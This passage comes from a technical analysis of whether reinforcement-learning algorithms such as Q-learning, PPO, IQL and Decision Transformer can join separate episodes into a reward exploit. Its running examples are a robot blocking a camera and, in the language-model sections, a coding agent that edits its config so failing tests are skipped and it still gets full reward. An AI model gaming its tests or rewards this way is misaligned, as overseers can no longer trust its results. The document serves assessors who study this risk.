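Decision Transformer never succeeded, but plain imitation, which has no bootstrapping and no requested return, performed both phases in sequence in 61% of attempts at the blocked drawer. The recorded behaviour completed the first phase of that task about 90% of the time, so an imitator that looked only at the current state usually reached the point where the other episodes began. Conservative Q-learning, a bootstrapping method that lowers its estimates for actions outside the data, did worse than plain imitation on both drawer tasks,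 so bootstrapping alone did not predict which learners did better. Its results also varied widely between runs.

### The AntMaze comparison

Much of the argument about stitching has centred on AntMaze, a set of tasks in the D4RL collection of offline datasets in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze to a goal. *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method, GCReinSL, with older ones, using scores for the older methods from the 2024 Reinformer paper. Reinformer is a relative of Decision Transformer that predicts the highest recorded return for a state and uses it as the target return. Implicit Q-learning, like conservative Q-learning, is a value-based method. Higher scores are better.

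| Maze and dataset | Conservative Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning | Decision Transformer | Reinformer | GCReinSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 94.8 | 84.0 | 64.5 | 84.4 | 80.1 |
| Small, diverse | 53.8 | 79.5 | 60.5 | 65.8 | 67.2 |
| Medium, play | 80.5 | 78.5 | 0.8 | 13.2 | 49.0 |
| Medium, diverse | 71.0 | 83.5 | 0.5 | 10.6 | 51.7 |
| Large, play | 34.8 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 38.2 |
| Large, diverse | 36.3 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 30.2 |

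The first three columns show scores for older algorithms, from 2020 and 2021. Decision Transformer was competitive in the small maze but almost useless in the larger ones, where the value-based methods still worked. The table reports the best score each method reached rather than its final score, which probably overstates how well all of them perform.

The gap is weaker evidence about stitching than it looks. *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the state-goal pairs used for testing in the D4RL mazes already occurred in the training distribution. A method could therefore do well without stitching, and one that did badly may have failed for other reasons. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also found that value-based methods did much better on AntMaze, but they attribute this to a shortage of high-return episodes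 as well as to the need for stitching. The return-conditioned methods beat TD3+BC on a set of just 25 human demonstrations of a pen-handling task.

Ghugare and colleagues therefore built mazes in which each data-collecting policy stayed within its own region, and tested agents on journeys between regions. Decision Transformer and RvS both struggled. Neither ten times as much data nor extra layers helped Decision Transformer much. They argue that what little success there was came from accidental regularities in the data. This is better evidence than AntMaze that the basic methods don't stitch reliably, because here the test pairs really were absent from the training episodes.

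### How researchers add stitching

Ghugare and colleagues add it by changing the training examples. Their methods mostly condition on a goal state instead of a return, so each example has a state, an action and a goal the agent reached later in the same episode. The algorithm first clusters similar recorded states. For some examples, it then picks a state from the goal's cluster, often from another episode, and replaces the goal with one from later in that state's episode. In the camera data, an example of blocking at S with J as its goal could get the new goal of having both boxes in the hole, taken from the episode that started at J. Blocking would then appear in the training data as the way to get from S to a double reward.

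This temporal data augmentation improved both Decision Transformer and RvS on five of six maze tasks. It also helped RvS on a return-conditioned task with two keys, each worth a reward of 1. The data came from two policies that each collected only one key, and at test time the agent was asked for a return of 2. However, similar states may not be connected, and Lei and colleagues report that agents trained this way often tried to walk through walls. With the robot, the algorithm might treat a box beside the camera's line of sight as equivalent to one that blocks it, and so teach an exploit that doesn't work.

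Zhou and colleagues instead generate whole new episodes. Their method learns a model of the environment and a policy that imitates the recorded behaviour, then runs that policy inside the model. It keeps only the simulated episodes with a higher predicted return than any recorded one, and trains a return-conditioned policy on them. In a maze where the best recorded return was 71.8, the resulting policy averaged 91.5, against 57.2 for Decision Transformer. The last column of the robot-arm table shows results for the same method.

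With the camera data, about one simulated episode from S in 21 would contain the complete exploit, because the recorded policy blocks 9 times in 19 at S and pushes in both boxes 1 time in 10 at J. The filter would discard this episode only because its return of 1.9 happens to be below the 2 already recorded from J. A filter that compared only episodes that start in the same state would keep it, and the new training set would contain the full exploit.

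GCReinSL, the method of Lei and colleagues, conditions the network on an estimate of each action's value under the recorded behaviour instead of the recorded return. The network also learns to predict the highest such value available in a state, using expectile regression, which penalises predictions that are too low more heavily than predictions that are too high. At test time, the network uses this prediction as its target. The method does not use bootstrapping. For goal-reaching tasks, a generative model estimates the values as probabilities of reaching the goal.

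Those values describe what the recorded policy would go on to do, not what the best policy could do. In the camera example, perfect estimates would match those of TD evaluation, so GCReinSL would push one box. This limit may partly explain why GCReinSL still does worse than implicit Q-learning in the larger mazes.

*GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses offline safe reinforcement learning, where the agent must earn as much reward as possible while keeping a separate cost below a limit. The method drops the history and treats each transition as its own training example. It labels each transition with the rewards and costs over many shorter stretches of its episode, as well as those up to the end, and randomly varies the targets so that the policy can handle unrealistic ones. It then uses expectile regression to estimate the highest reward in the data that is achievable within the cost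 limit, and the policy uses that estimate as its goal.

Averaged over eight tasks with tight limits, GAS earned about as much reward as a constrained version of Decision Transformer (0.66 against 0.67), but its cost was 0.67 of the limit, while the other method exceeded the limit by 12%. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to stitching, though they note that they use the word slightly differently from researchers who work with bootstrapping. The camera example shows the difference. Every stretch of a recorded episode that begins with blocking at S has a return of −0.1, however short it is, so the reward of 2 at J never reaches the estimate for blocking, and GAS with an exact table would push one box.

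### What an assessor can infer from the label

If a return-conditioned policy learned from the actual returns of a fixed set of real episodes, its training gives it no basis for choosing a setup to reach a requested return unless at least one of those episodes went on from that setup to that return. The label "return-conditioned" does not support a much broader inference.

An assessor should first find out where the returns came from. Liu and colleagues mention QDT, a variant of Decision Transformer that replaces the recorded returns with values from a separate value-learning method. If Q-learning supplied the labels for the camera data, blocking would be labelled 1.9, and a request for 1.9 would produce the exploit, even though the policy network would still only imitate. If the training set includes simulated or relabelled episodes, the assessor needs to search that set as well as the original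 logs.

The return requested from the policy also matters. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tuned RvS with targets of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 times the maximum return, so requesting more than the data contain is not unusual. For such requests, the assessor should check how often the recorded policy performs the suspected setup and whether the trained policy receives the history as input, because RvS stitched episodes together when the setup was common and the policy did not receive the history.

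As with Monte Carlo learning, the protection may not last if the agent keeps collecting episodes. If it completes the whole exploit by accident even a single time, it can learn to copy that episode when asked for a high return.

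## Checking how far an algorithm relies on its own value estimates

Names such as "actor-critic" and "PPO" tell an assessor as little about stitching as "return-conditioned" does. The update rule tells more, and three questions bring out what matters in it:

- Does the update bootstrap, or does it use only complete observed returns?
- If it bootstraps, does it value the next state by the best action available there, or by what the current policy would do?
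- Does it return to old experience, or learn only from episodes that the current policy has just produced?

Q-learning with a replay buffer bootstraps from the best action and keeps old experience, so it can acquire a stitched exploit most easily.

### Answers that are easy to get wrong

An algorithm can have a value network and still not bootstrap. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions that turned out well, and many train a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each state. Subtracting this prediction from the return that followed an action gives the action's advantage, which measures how much better it did than expected. If that return includes all the actual rewards up to the end of the episode, the critic is only a baseline. Subtracting its prediction lowers the return of every action at S by the same amount, so it can't change how the actions rank.

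A method without TD learning can still bootstrap, meaning that it computes one value estimate from others. *RL without TD learning* (Park, 2025) describes Transitive RL, a method for reaching goal states. Instead of using the usual step-by-step update, it estimates the value of getting from a state to a goal by multiplying two other estimates, one for getting from the state to a midpoint and one for getting from there to the goal.

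Some methods fall between the best action and the current policy's action. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) values a state by an expectile of the values of the recorded actions. A setting τ controls the expectile, which equals the average at τ = 0.5 and approaches the maximum as τ approaches 1. At J, the camera data contain nine idles worth 0 and one double push worth 2, so the expectile V satisfies

τ × (2 − V) = (1 − τ) × 9 × V, which gives V = 2τ / (9 − 8τ)

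With τ at 0.9, V(J) is 1 and blocking the camera is worth 0.9, so the robot pushes in one box. With τ at 0.95, V(J) is about 1.36 and blocking is worth about 1.26, so the robot blocks the camera. The robot's choice changes at a τ of about 0.917. Unlike a maximum, the expectile falls as failures become more common. If the data held 99 idles instead of nine, V(J) would be only 0.32 at a τ of 0.95.

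It can also be unclear how old the data is. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method widely used for language models, often makes several passes over each batch of episodes. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) still classes it as on-policy, meaning it learns from the current policy's behaviour, because the policy changes only slightly during those passes. But in large distributed systems, the copy of the model that generates episodes can lag behind the copy in training. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) propose a method that tolerates a lag of more than 400 gradient steps. Old data alone doesn't join episodes, though, because a complete return stays the same no matter how late the learner uses it.

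| Family | Does it bootstrap? | How it values the next state | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network (DQN) and variants | Yes | Best action | Replay buffer |
| TD3 | Yes | Action of a policy trained to maximise the critic | Replay buffer |
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | Yes | Best action, with estimates for unrecorded actions pushed down | Usually a fixed dataset |
| IQL | Yes | Expectile of recorded actions | Usually a fixed dataset |
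| Actor-critic methods and PPO with generalised advantage estimation | Depends on λ | Average under the current policy | Usually fresh episodes |
| REINFORCE | No | Not needed | Fresh episodes |
| Critic-free group methods such as GRPO | Usually no | Not needed | Fresh groups of episodes |

DQN is Q-learning with a neural network, trained on transitions drawn from a replay buffer. TD3 handles continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, where a computer can't list every action and pick the best. It trains a policy to output the action with the highest estimated value and uses that action to compute the target, so an assessor should treat it as bootstrapping from the best action. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, weights each action by the return that followed.

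### Targets that mix rewards and estimates

The entry for PPO depends on a setting, λ, that controls how soon the target switches from observed rewards to the critic's estimates. An n-step return adds up n observed rewards and then uses the estimate for the state that follows:

G(t, n) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + … + γⁿ⁻¹·r(t+n−1) + γⁿ·V(s(t+n))

TD(0) uses n = 1. If the episode ends within n steps, there is no later state whose value needs estimating, so the n-step return equals the complete return, as McGill University's *Lecture 8* explains.

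The λ-return is a weighted average of all the n-step returns, in which each weight is λ times the one before:

G(t, λ) = (1 − λ) × [G(t, 1) + λ·G(t, 2) + λ²·G(t, 3) + …]

The λ-return equals the one-step TD target at λ = 0 and the Monte Carlo return at λ = 1. Daley, White and Machado (2024) note in *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning* that generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the usual way to estimate advantages in PPO, uses the same return. GAE subtracts the critic's estimate for the current state from the λ-return.

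Suppose the robot blocks the camera for a reward of −0.1, reaches J and then idles for d steps until time runs out. It could still push in both boxes at any of those steps, so let the critic give J and every later state the same value, V. Without discounting, the n-step return for blocking is −0.1 + V for every n from 1 to d. For any larger n it is −0.1, because the episode has ended. The weights on the first d returns add up to

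(1 − λ) × (1 + λ + … + λᵈ⁻¹) = 1 − λᵈ

so the λ-return for blocking is

−0.1 + V × (1 − λᵈ)

The formula also applies to a setup of d moves that ends at J and leads to a single idle, if the first move carries the whole penalty and the critic already assigns the value V to every state up to J. In both cases, d is the number of states where the critic's estimate can replace the recorded failure.

With V at 2, blocking has to score above 1 to beat pushing in one box.

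| λ | Smallest d at which blocking beats pushing one box |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 80 |
| 1 | never |

At a λ of 0.95, blocking scores 0.97 with fifteen idle steps and 1.02 with sixteen. This case favours the exploit, because a critic that gave lower values to states near the end of the episode would produce a lower score.

An n-step target changes abruptly with n. If a Q-learner has learned a value of 2 for these states, its target for blocking is 1.9 when n is at most d and −0.1 when n is larger. Long targets are biased when the recorded actions differ from the best ones, and Daley and colleagues report that engineers commonly ignore this bias. In the camera data, the bias works against the exploit because the recorded idling lowers the target for blocking.

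### When the critic follows the current policy

PPO's critic estimates the return under the current policy, so a value of 2 at J is correct only if that policy always pushes in both boxes from there. Let p again be the probability that this policy pushes in both boxes at J. Even at λ = 0, where bootstrapping has its full effect, V(J) has to exceed 1.1, as in TD evaluation, so p has to be above 0.55.

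PPO has also discarded its old episodes, so it needs new setups. Once p is above 0.55, a robot that blocks the camera will usually go on to push in both boxes, and the episode will contain the whole exploit. The chance that three setups in a row end without the whole exploit is below 0.45³, or about 9%. A Monte Carlo learner could also learn from the episodes that contain it. Bootstrapping mainly speeds up the learning, because it replaces a return that is sometimes 1.9 and sometimes −0.1 with the critic's steady estimate.

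PPO can start reinforcing blocking a little earlier than this, because it raises the probability of any action that is worth more than the policy's average at S, which is about 0.48 in the recorded data. But pushing in one box has a larger advantage until blocking is worth more than 1, and the average at S rises towards 1 as the robot pushes in one box more often.

Q-learning on replayed data can learn to prefer the setup even if the current policy doesn't yet exploit J and no new episode contains the setup. If an investigator finds that an agent trained by PPO on fresh data performs a setup and then an exploit, the training episodes from around the time it began to prefer the setup should include some that contain both. If the agent was trained by Q-learning, finding no such episodes would be unsurprising.

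### Language-model agents with Q-functions

A replay buffer makes bootstrapping from the current policy much more powerful, and some language-model agents use both. For these agents, an action is either a single token (a word or part of one) or a whole reply. The state is usually the history of the interaction so far, as in *Planning without Search* (2025). Separate episodes may rarely share such a state, which limits how well any update rule can stitch them together.

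Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) adapted IQL to language models in 2022. It learns from a fixed dataset, usually treats each token as an action, and favours high-valued actions through an expectile. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares it with a Monte Carlo method that fits a network to the rewards that actually followed each action. Both methods make high-valued actions more likely when the model runs, so an assessor has to look at the training objective to tell them apart.

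Token-level Q-learning has practical problems because a long conversation contains so many steps. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) reports that ILQL took more than ten days to converge on one task, while imitating successful episodes took less than a day. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026), a study of code-writing models, instead uses policy gradients on stored data, partly because ILQL's developers had reported instability when they derived a policy from the learned values.

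ArCHer treats each reply as one action for its critic. The critic learns by TD from all past interactions, and it estimates the next state's value using the replies the current policy would give in that state. A separate policy-gradient step then trains the model to write replies that the critic scores highly. In experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters, ArCHer needed about a hundredth as much interaction as on-policy methods.

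In the camera example, ArCHer could acquire the stitched exploit. Suppose the robot learns to push in both boxes from episodes that start at J. Once p is above 0.55, the critic values the earlier blocking actions above 1. The policy step samples new actions at stored states and scores them with the critic, without carrying them out, so it could make blocking more likely at S before the robot blocks the camera again. The condition on p is the same as for PPO, but the complete exploit needn't appear in any episode.

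*Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains agents that operate an Android phone from screenshots. A critic learns by TD from a fixed dataset (1,296 episodes for web shopping). For each recorded screen, a model that imitates the dataset proposes 16 actions, and the agent learns to copy the one with the highest estimated value if it is better than average. On the web-shopping test, the agent succeeded 58.0% of the time, against 37.5% with a critic trained on Monte Carlo returns. Bai and colleagues attribute the gap to noise in Monte Carlo estimates. They also suggest that value functions help the agent combine imperfect data, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

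Whether Digi-Q would learn the camera exploit depends on whether its training alternates between the critic and the policy. Its critic estimates the next state's value under a given policy. If the engineers train the critic once, on the policy that imitates the data, V(J) is 0.2 and blocking is worth 0.1. The agent would still learn to push in both boxes at J, because that is the only action there with an above-average value. If the engineers then retrained the critic on the improved policy, the value of blocking would rise towards 1.9. An assessor therefore needs to know the training schedule as well as the formulas for the critic and the policy.

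Later work continues in this direction. *VLM Q-Learning* (2025) applies off-policy Q-learning to agents that take images as input. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) trains an IQL-style critic on individual stored transitions instead of whole episodes and treats each reply as one action.

### What PPO means for a language model

The effect of a given λ depends on what counts as a step. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare a version of PPO that treats each token as a step with one that treats each reply as a step. They conclude that the token-level version needs both γ and λ at 1, because an episode can run to thousands of tokens and even slightly lower settings make training diverge. At those settings the critic is only a baseline, and the method learns from complete returns. The reply-level version worked best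 with γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.9, so it does bootstrap between turns.

*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines token-level and turn-level steps. Its token-level critic uses γ = λ = 1, and its turn-level critic uses γ = λ = 0.95. The turn-level advantage sets the average credit for a reply, and the token-level values only shift credit between tokens within that reply. An assessor checking whether value passes between turns should therefore look at the turn-level settings.

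Discounting changes the result for the camera. With both settings, the λ-return for blocking becomes

−0.1 + V × γ(1 − λ) × (1 − (γλ)ᵈ) / (1 − γλ)

With V at 2 and one turn per step, Turn-PPO's settings favour blocking once the robot idles for at least nine turns. With VETTA's turn-level settings, the score stays at or below 0.87 however long the robot idles. A complete exploit would still return −0.1 + 0.95 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent could learn the exploit from an episode that contained all of it.

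Some PPO training passes no value between turns. Chen and colleagues describe a common baseline that copies the reward for the whole episode to the end of every reply and then computes GAE separately within each reply. The value estimate for the next turn never enters the target, whatever λ is. For comparison, they built a version that computes GAE across turns. Readers can't tell which version was used if a report gives only "PPO, λ = 0.95".

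Critics can improve performance, so engineers have a reason to use them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the main alternative, has no critic. It samples several episodes of the same task, compares their total rewards and gives every token in an episode the same advantage. In tests on simulated shopping and a box-pushing puzzle, Li and colleagues found that GRPO training crashed in three of five settings, while neither version of PPO crashed in any. Newer work extends critics to longer tasks. *FOCUS* (2026) trains a critic with recursive updates between the points at which a long-running agent condenses its context, and *T2SPO* (2026) includes a version with a turn-level PPO critic.

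### Bootstrapping without a critic

GRPO uses complete returns, but some methods derived from it bootstrap without training a critic. *Gated-BEPO* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares several that identify states that recur across a group of episodes. GiGPO compares the actions that different episodes took in the same state, but it scores each action by the outcome of its own episode, so value doesn't pass between episodes. GraphGPO merges the repeated states into one graph and values each state by its shortest path to a successful end. That path can begin in one episode and finish in another.

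Gated-BEPO also merges repeated states, then repeatedly updates each state's value from the average of the rewards and next-state values that followed it. In the camera data, this would give J a value of 0.2, while using the maximum instead, as Q-learning does, would give it a value of 2. On a set of simulated household tasks, averaging had a 90.4% success rate, compared with 65.4% for the maximum. Yan and colleagues suggest that the maximum gives too much weight to rare transitions, or to states that look the same but are different. A single double push at J is also a rare transition, so averaging is less likely to produce a stitched exploit.

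Applying GAE to these values worked best with an intermediate λ. On the shopping task, the success rate was 64.6% with λ at 0, 75.9% at 0.8 and 68.9% at 1. The comparison used a single training seed, but like the Turn-PPO results, it suggests that partial bootstrapping works better than complete returns.

Gated-BEPO can join only episodes from the same group, because it builds a separate graph for each group. All eight episodes in a group begin in the same ordinary start state, so any episode that contains the exploit segment from J must have reached J from that state and therefore contains a whole exploit. Merging states could still pass the value of J to a different setup in another episode, but an auditor could already see how the exploit works from the episodes in the group.

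### What developers disclose

These examples come from research papers, mostly on open models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't establish how companies train their leading commercial agents. DeepSeek has reported using GRPO, which has no critic, for a stage of training its reasoning model R1, but other developers may use a critic to train their agents. Park wrote in 2025 that engineers had reasonably good recipes for scaling up PPO and GRPO, but still lacked an off-policy method that scaled to complex, long tasks. That makes large-scale Q-learning less likely, though it is one researcher's judgement and isn't evidence about any particular company.

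If a developer names only the algorithm, the assessor should ask what γ and λ are, what counts as a step, whether GAE continues across turns, and how old the oldest data in an update is. Without these details, the assessor can't tell whether the algorithm bootstraps between turns.

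## Checking whether separate episodes can be connected

Bootstrapping can pass value between two episodes only at states that the learner treats as the same or similar. In the camera data, nine episodes reached J and another started there, so they were easy to connect. A small change to the recorded state would have prevented the connection.

Suppose the engineers add a step counter to the state, which is sensible when episodes can time out, and leave the grid, the reward and the update rule unchanged. A robot that blocks the camera from S reaches the junction on step ten, while the robot that started with the camera blocked was there on step zero. A lookup table stores a separate number for every state and action, so it now has two rows for this situation instead of one. In the row for step ten, the only recorded action is idling, and the estimate for pushing in both boxes stays at its initial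 value of 0. Q-learning therefore values blocking at −0.1 + 0 = −0.1, the same as a Monte Carlo method, and the robot pushes in one box.

A neural network might still join these episodes. Its inputs for the two states differ in a single number, so what it learns about step zero will probably affect its estimate for step ten. An assessor therefore needs to know which recorded states give the learner identical inputs and which others it is likely to treat alike.

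### Exact and generalised stitching

Bortkiewicz and colleagues call these cases exact and generalised stitching. In exact stitching, one episode leads from a start s to a state w, another leads from w to a goal g, and no episode leads from s to g. In generalised stitching, the episode from s ends at one state, the episode that reaches g begins at a different one, and no state in the data connects them. The original camera example is exact stitching, but adding the step counter makes it generalised.

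They argue that exact junctions are rare outside small examples. An ant walking on a sheet of paper will often cross its own path, but a fly in an empty room hardly ever will. The state of a robot that sees through a camera has far more dimensions than the fly's. In such settings, value can pass between episodes only if the network gives similar values to similar states.

*Graph-Assisted Stitching* and other work on robots mostly concern movement, but separate episodes can also be joined in planning problems. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trains a scheduling system on recorded schedules, including random ones. It describes joining episodes at identical states and at states that the network's encoder maps to similar representations. The trained system did better than the policies that produced its data, which is consistent with stitching but doesn't prove it. The paper also points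 out that a dataset of practical size is unlikely to contain a complete optimal schedule, and much more likely to contain useful pieces of one across many episodes. Such a dataset is also much more likely to contain pieces of a long exploit in separate episodes than the whole exploit in one.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues also distinguish closed tests from open ones. A test is closed if the agent can carry out every solution without leaving the states in its training data, and open if solutions are likely to take it outside those states. The camera exploit is closed because the robot has data for S, J and every move between them. If the robot left the blocking box one square away from its recorded position, pushing in the other box could produce layouts that no episode contains. The robot would then depend on estimates for states where it has no data, and might fail even if it had correctly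 learned to value the setup.

### When the state is the whole transcript

Language-model agents are an extreme case. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) uses the usual mathematical description, in which the state is the prompt plus every token so far, and each action adds a token to the end. If the agent uses tools, the state also includes their outputs.

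Once two transcripts differ at one token, they remain different, even if every later token is the same. The transcripts that can follow a prompt therefore form a tree whose branches never rejoin, so only one path leads to each state.

This makes a stitched exploit impossible in a lookup table. Joining the two segments would require an episode that passes through the junction state and then collects the faulty reward. But the junction state is a transcript that includes the setup, so that episode would already contain the whole exploit. A Q-learner can still compare continuations of the same opening and prefer the best one. If the environment is deterministic, rewards are not discounted, and only actions that appear in the data count, its value for an opening is the highest return among the recorded episodes that began that way.

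The one exception arises because engineers sometimes start new episodes from saved transcripts of old ones. If a saved transcript ends just after a setup, a new episode can begin at exactly that state and find the exploit, and the table can then pass the exploit's value back to the setup in the old episode. An auditor would see both segments in the new episode only by reading its prompt as well as the agent's new actions.

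Changing the algorithm doesn't remove the obstacle. *ShiQ* (2025) adapts Q-learning to language models by treating the network's output for each possible next token as an action value, but its states are still token sequences. If the values were stored in a table, with one entry per state and action, updates could carry value back along a transcript and into the opening it shares with other transcripts, but not into a different branch.

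Only the network's generalisation can therefore connect transcripts that have diverged. Suppose a coding agent edits a configuration file so that the test suite skips failing tests, then runs out of turns while working on the program and earns no reward. In another episode, the repository already has that configuration. The agent submits a broken program, every remaining test passes, and it receives full reward. The transcripts share little text, but both describe a repository whose test suite skips failing tests. A language model may well represent the two situations similarly, and a bootstrapping critic could then raise its value estimate for editing the configuration.

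Most training runs for language models don't bootstrap, so they give value learning little opportunity to connect separate episodes. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* reports that most methods use Monte Carlo updates by default, and leaves open whether deeper bootstrapping would do better. *Le Critique* (2026) advises against low values of λ in this setting because relying on the critic biases training.

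### How summaries and resets restore junctions

A state that omits part of the history lets TD learning combine data from different episodes. Using the whole history as the state leaves out nothing that could affect the future, but Cheikhi and Russo point out that it can also remove the benefit of TD. If the checkout state in their web-shop example also recorded which page each visitor had seen, there would be a separate checkout state for every version of the page, and TD would behave just like Monte Carlo.

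Some long-running agents forget their past by periodically clearing their context and continuing with only the task description and the files on disk. If the coding agent does this after editing the configuration, its state is exactly the same as at the start of an episode that began with the same task and the edited repository. This restores an exact junction between the two episodes, so Q-learning can value the edit using the reward from the other episode, as it did with the camera.

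A written summary has a weaker effect. Two free-form summaries of the same situation will rarely match exactly, but they leave out most of the text that made the transcripts different, so a network is more likely to treat them alike. A summary with fixed fields, such as the files changed and the number of tests passing, can match exactly. It can also leave out something important and join situations that only look alike, which is one of the value errors in the next section.

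Engineers may also give the value function a compact description of the environment while the agent still sees the transcript. Gated-BEPO does this when it merges recurring states. An assessor who looked only at the policy's input would miss the points where this description connects separate episodes.

Context resets can also make an ordinary exploit look as if it was stitched together from separate episodes. If the training system logs each context window as a separate episode, the setup may be in one log and the faulty reward in the next, even though the agent completed the setup and then received the reward during the same task. The assessor should rejoin the windows from each task before concluding that no episode contained the whole exploit.

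### A maze described in words

*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) tested stitching with language models. Two of the benchmark's eight text-based tasks, a maze and a house, have training data designed to require stitching.

For the maze, they divided the grid into three parts and kept each recorded episode inside one of them. A maze-solving program chose 15% of the moves and the rest were random. Only episodes that started in the same part as the goal could reach it, so an agent starting elsewhere had to join segments across the boundaries. Each move gave a reward of −1 until the agent reached the goal, and each episode had a limit of 100 moves. The dataset has about 1,240 episodes, 11% of them successful.

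In the house, the agent has to pick up stale food in the living room and put it in the kitchen fridge. One recorded policy acted well in the half of the house near the kitchen and at random elsewhere, and another did the reverse. This setup separates the skills less strictly than the maze does, because an agent moving at random can still wander into the other half.

Both tasks come in two versions. In the fully observed version, the text includes the agent's location. The partially observed version leaves it out, so the agent has to work out where it is from its history.

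The table shows average reward on a scale where 0 is the minimum, 50 is the dataset average and 100 is the maximum. ILQL is the bootstrapping method from the previous section, and the Monte Carlo column shows its counterpart trained on observed returns.

| Task | Imitation | Monte Carlo | ILQL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, location given | 58.2 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| Maze, location hidden | 53.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 |
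| House, location given | 53.7 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 |
| House, location hidden | 49.7 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Guess My City | 30.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |

In the maze with locations, ILQL was almost perfect, averaging about 7 moves compared with 48 for Monte Carlo. This is good evidence that a language model trained by bootstrapping can combine segments when the text identifies where they meet. ILQL used an expectile setting of 0.99 here, which is close to taking the maximum, and 0.7 on the other tasks. Abdulhai and colleagues also built a version of the maze without text, in which DQN and conservative Q-learning both scored 100. PPO collected its own episodes, so it could find complete routes without stitching, but its training in the maze was unstable.

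The experiment can't separate the effect of losing junctions from the effect of losing information. Hiding the location lowered ILQL's score by about 24 points and Monte Carlo's by about 23. Losing its junctions would explain ILQL's drop, but an agent that doesn't know where it is will do worse with any method. ILQL lost more raw reward than Monte Carlo, 46 against 32, though Monte Carlo had fallen almost to the dataset average and had little left to lose.

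ILQL still beat Monte Carlo comfortably without location information. Part of that lead may come from the network treating similar histories alike. Some short histories from different parts of the maze may also be identical, since they don't record where the agent started.

Abdulhai and colleagues also count the chess tasks as tests of stitching, because the recorded games mix good moves with bad ones. But 93% of the positions in the endgame data are unique, which leaves few exact junctions. ILQL did worse than Monte Carlo on the endgame task and on the tasks with richer dialogue. They suggest that full TD learning may be harder to scale to complex text, but a shortage of junctions could produce the same result.

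These experiments used GPT-2 models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the maze and house experiments used GPT-2 small. The benchmark appeared at a conference in 2025. Newer tests of stitching have mostly used grids and robots, so there is little evidence about larger language models.

### Moving boxes on a grid

The most careful comparison of exact and generalised stitching is the box-moving study by Bortkiewicz and colleagues. An agent on a square grid can move in four directions, pick up a box and put one down. Its goal is a picture of the board with every box in its target position. There are no walls, and the agent lifts boxes instead of pushing them, so it can't get one stuck in a corner. States are discrete, so the experimenters can tell whether the agent has been in exactly the same state before.

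The experiments used TD and Monte Carlo versions of both DQN and C-learning, a goal-reaching method. They also used contrastive RL (CRL), a Monte Carlo method that learns which future states tend to follow an action. Each run collected 500 million transitions, and most results combine five random seeds. The description of the experiments gives 5 million network updates per run, but the list of settings gives 1 million.

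The Quarters test uses the diagonal transfers mentioned earlier to measure exact stitching on a six-by-six board. An agent could complete a diagonal transfer by making two familiar transfers between adjacent quarters. The junction is the state in which all the boxes are in a neighbouring quarter. Because the agents explored during training, the design controls which transfers they had to make but not every path they took.

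DQN's success rate on the diagonal fell from near-perfect with one box to 0% with four. It was still the only method with any real success as the number of boxes grew, since CRL and Monte Carlo C-learning did poorly even with one box.

Counting the possible layouts helps explain this. If the agent moves boxes only between adjacent quarters, every layout along the way fits inside two adjacent quarters. The table shows how many of all possible layouts meet this condition.

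| Boxes | Possible layouts | Within two adjacent quarters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 100% |
| 2 | 630 | 468 | 74% |
| 3 | 7,140 | 2,928 | 41% |
| 4 | 58,905 | 11,736 | 20% |

With one box, the test is effectively closed. With four boxes, if an agent moves one all the way to the diagonal quarter while the others are still at the start, it creates a layout that never occurs in normal training transfers. Bortkiewicz and colleagues saw this mistake more often as they added boxes. They suggest that the number of states grows beyond what TD updates can stitch, but DQN's failures may be due more to unfamiliar layouts than to difficulty passing value through the junction.

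The paper's Few-to-Many test measures generalised stitching. In training, some boxes start on their targets and the agent has to move only the rest, but in the test it has to move them all. The targets aren't part of the board the agent sees, so every layout is familiar and only its combination with the goal is new. According to the paper, no training segment starts from a board with every box still to move, so by design no shared junction is available.

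On a five-by-five board with three boxes, one already in place during training, most methods did nearly as well in the test as in training. TD DQN had almost no gap between the two, but several Monte Carlo methods also had small gaps. The exception was Monte Carlo DQN, which did poorly, probably because it explored badly. In another test, CRL still performed well with four boxes after training in which it had to move only three. The gap widened for every method tested as more boxes started on their targets in training.

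A learner can therefore stitch without bootstrapping if its network gives similar values to similar combinations of state and goal. But the results don't show that generalised stitching is easier than exact stitching. The exact test became open as the number of boxes grew, while the generalised test was always closed, so the effect of the type of stitching can't be separated from the effect of the test being open or closed.

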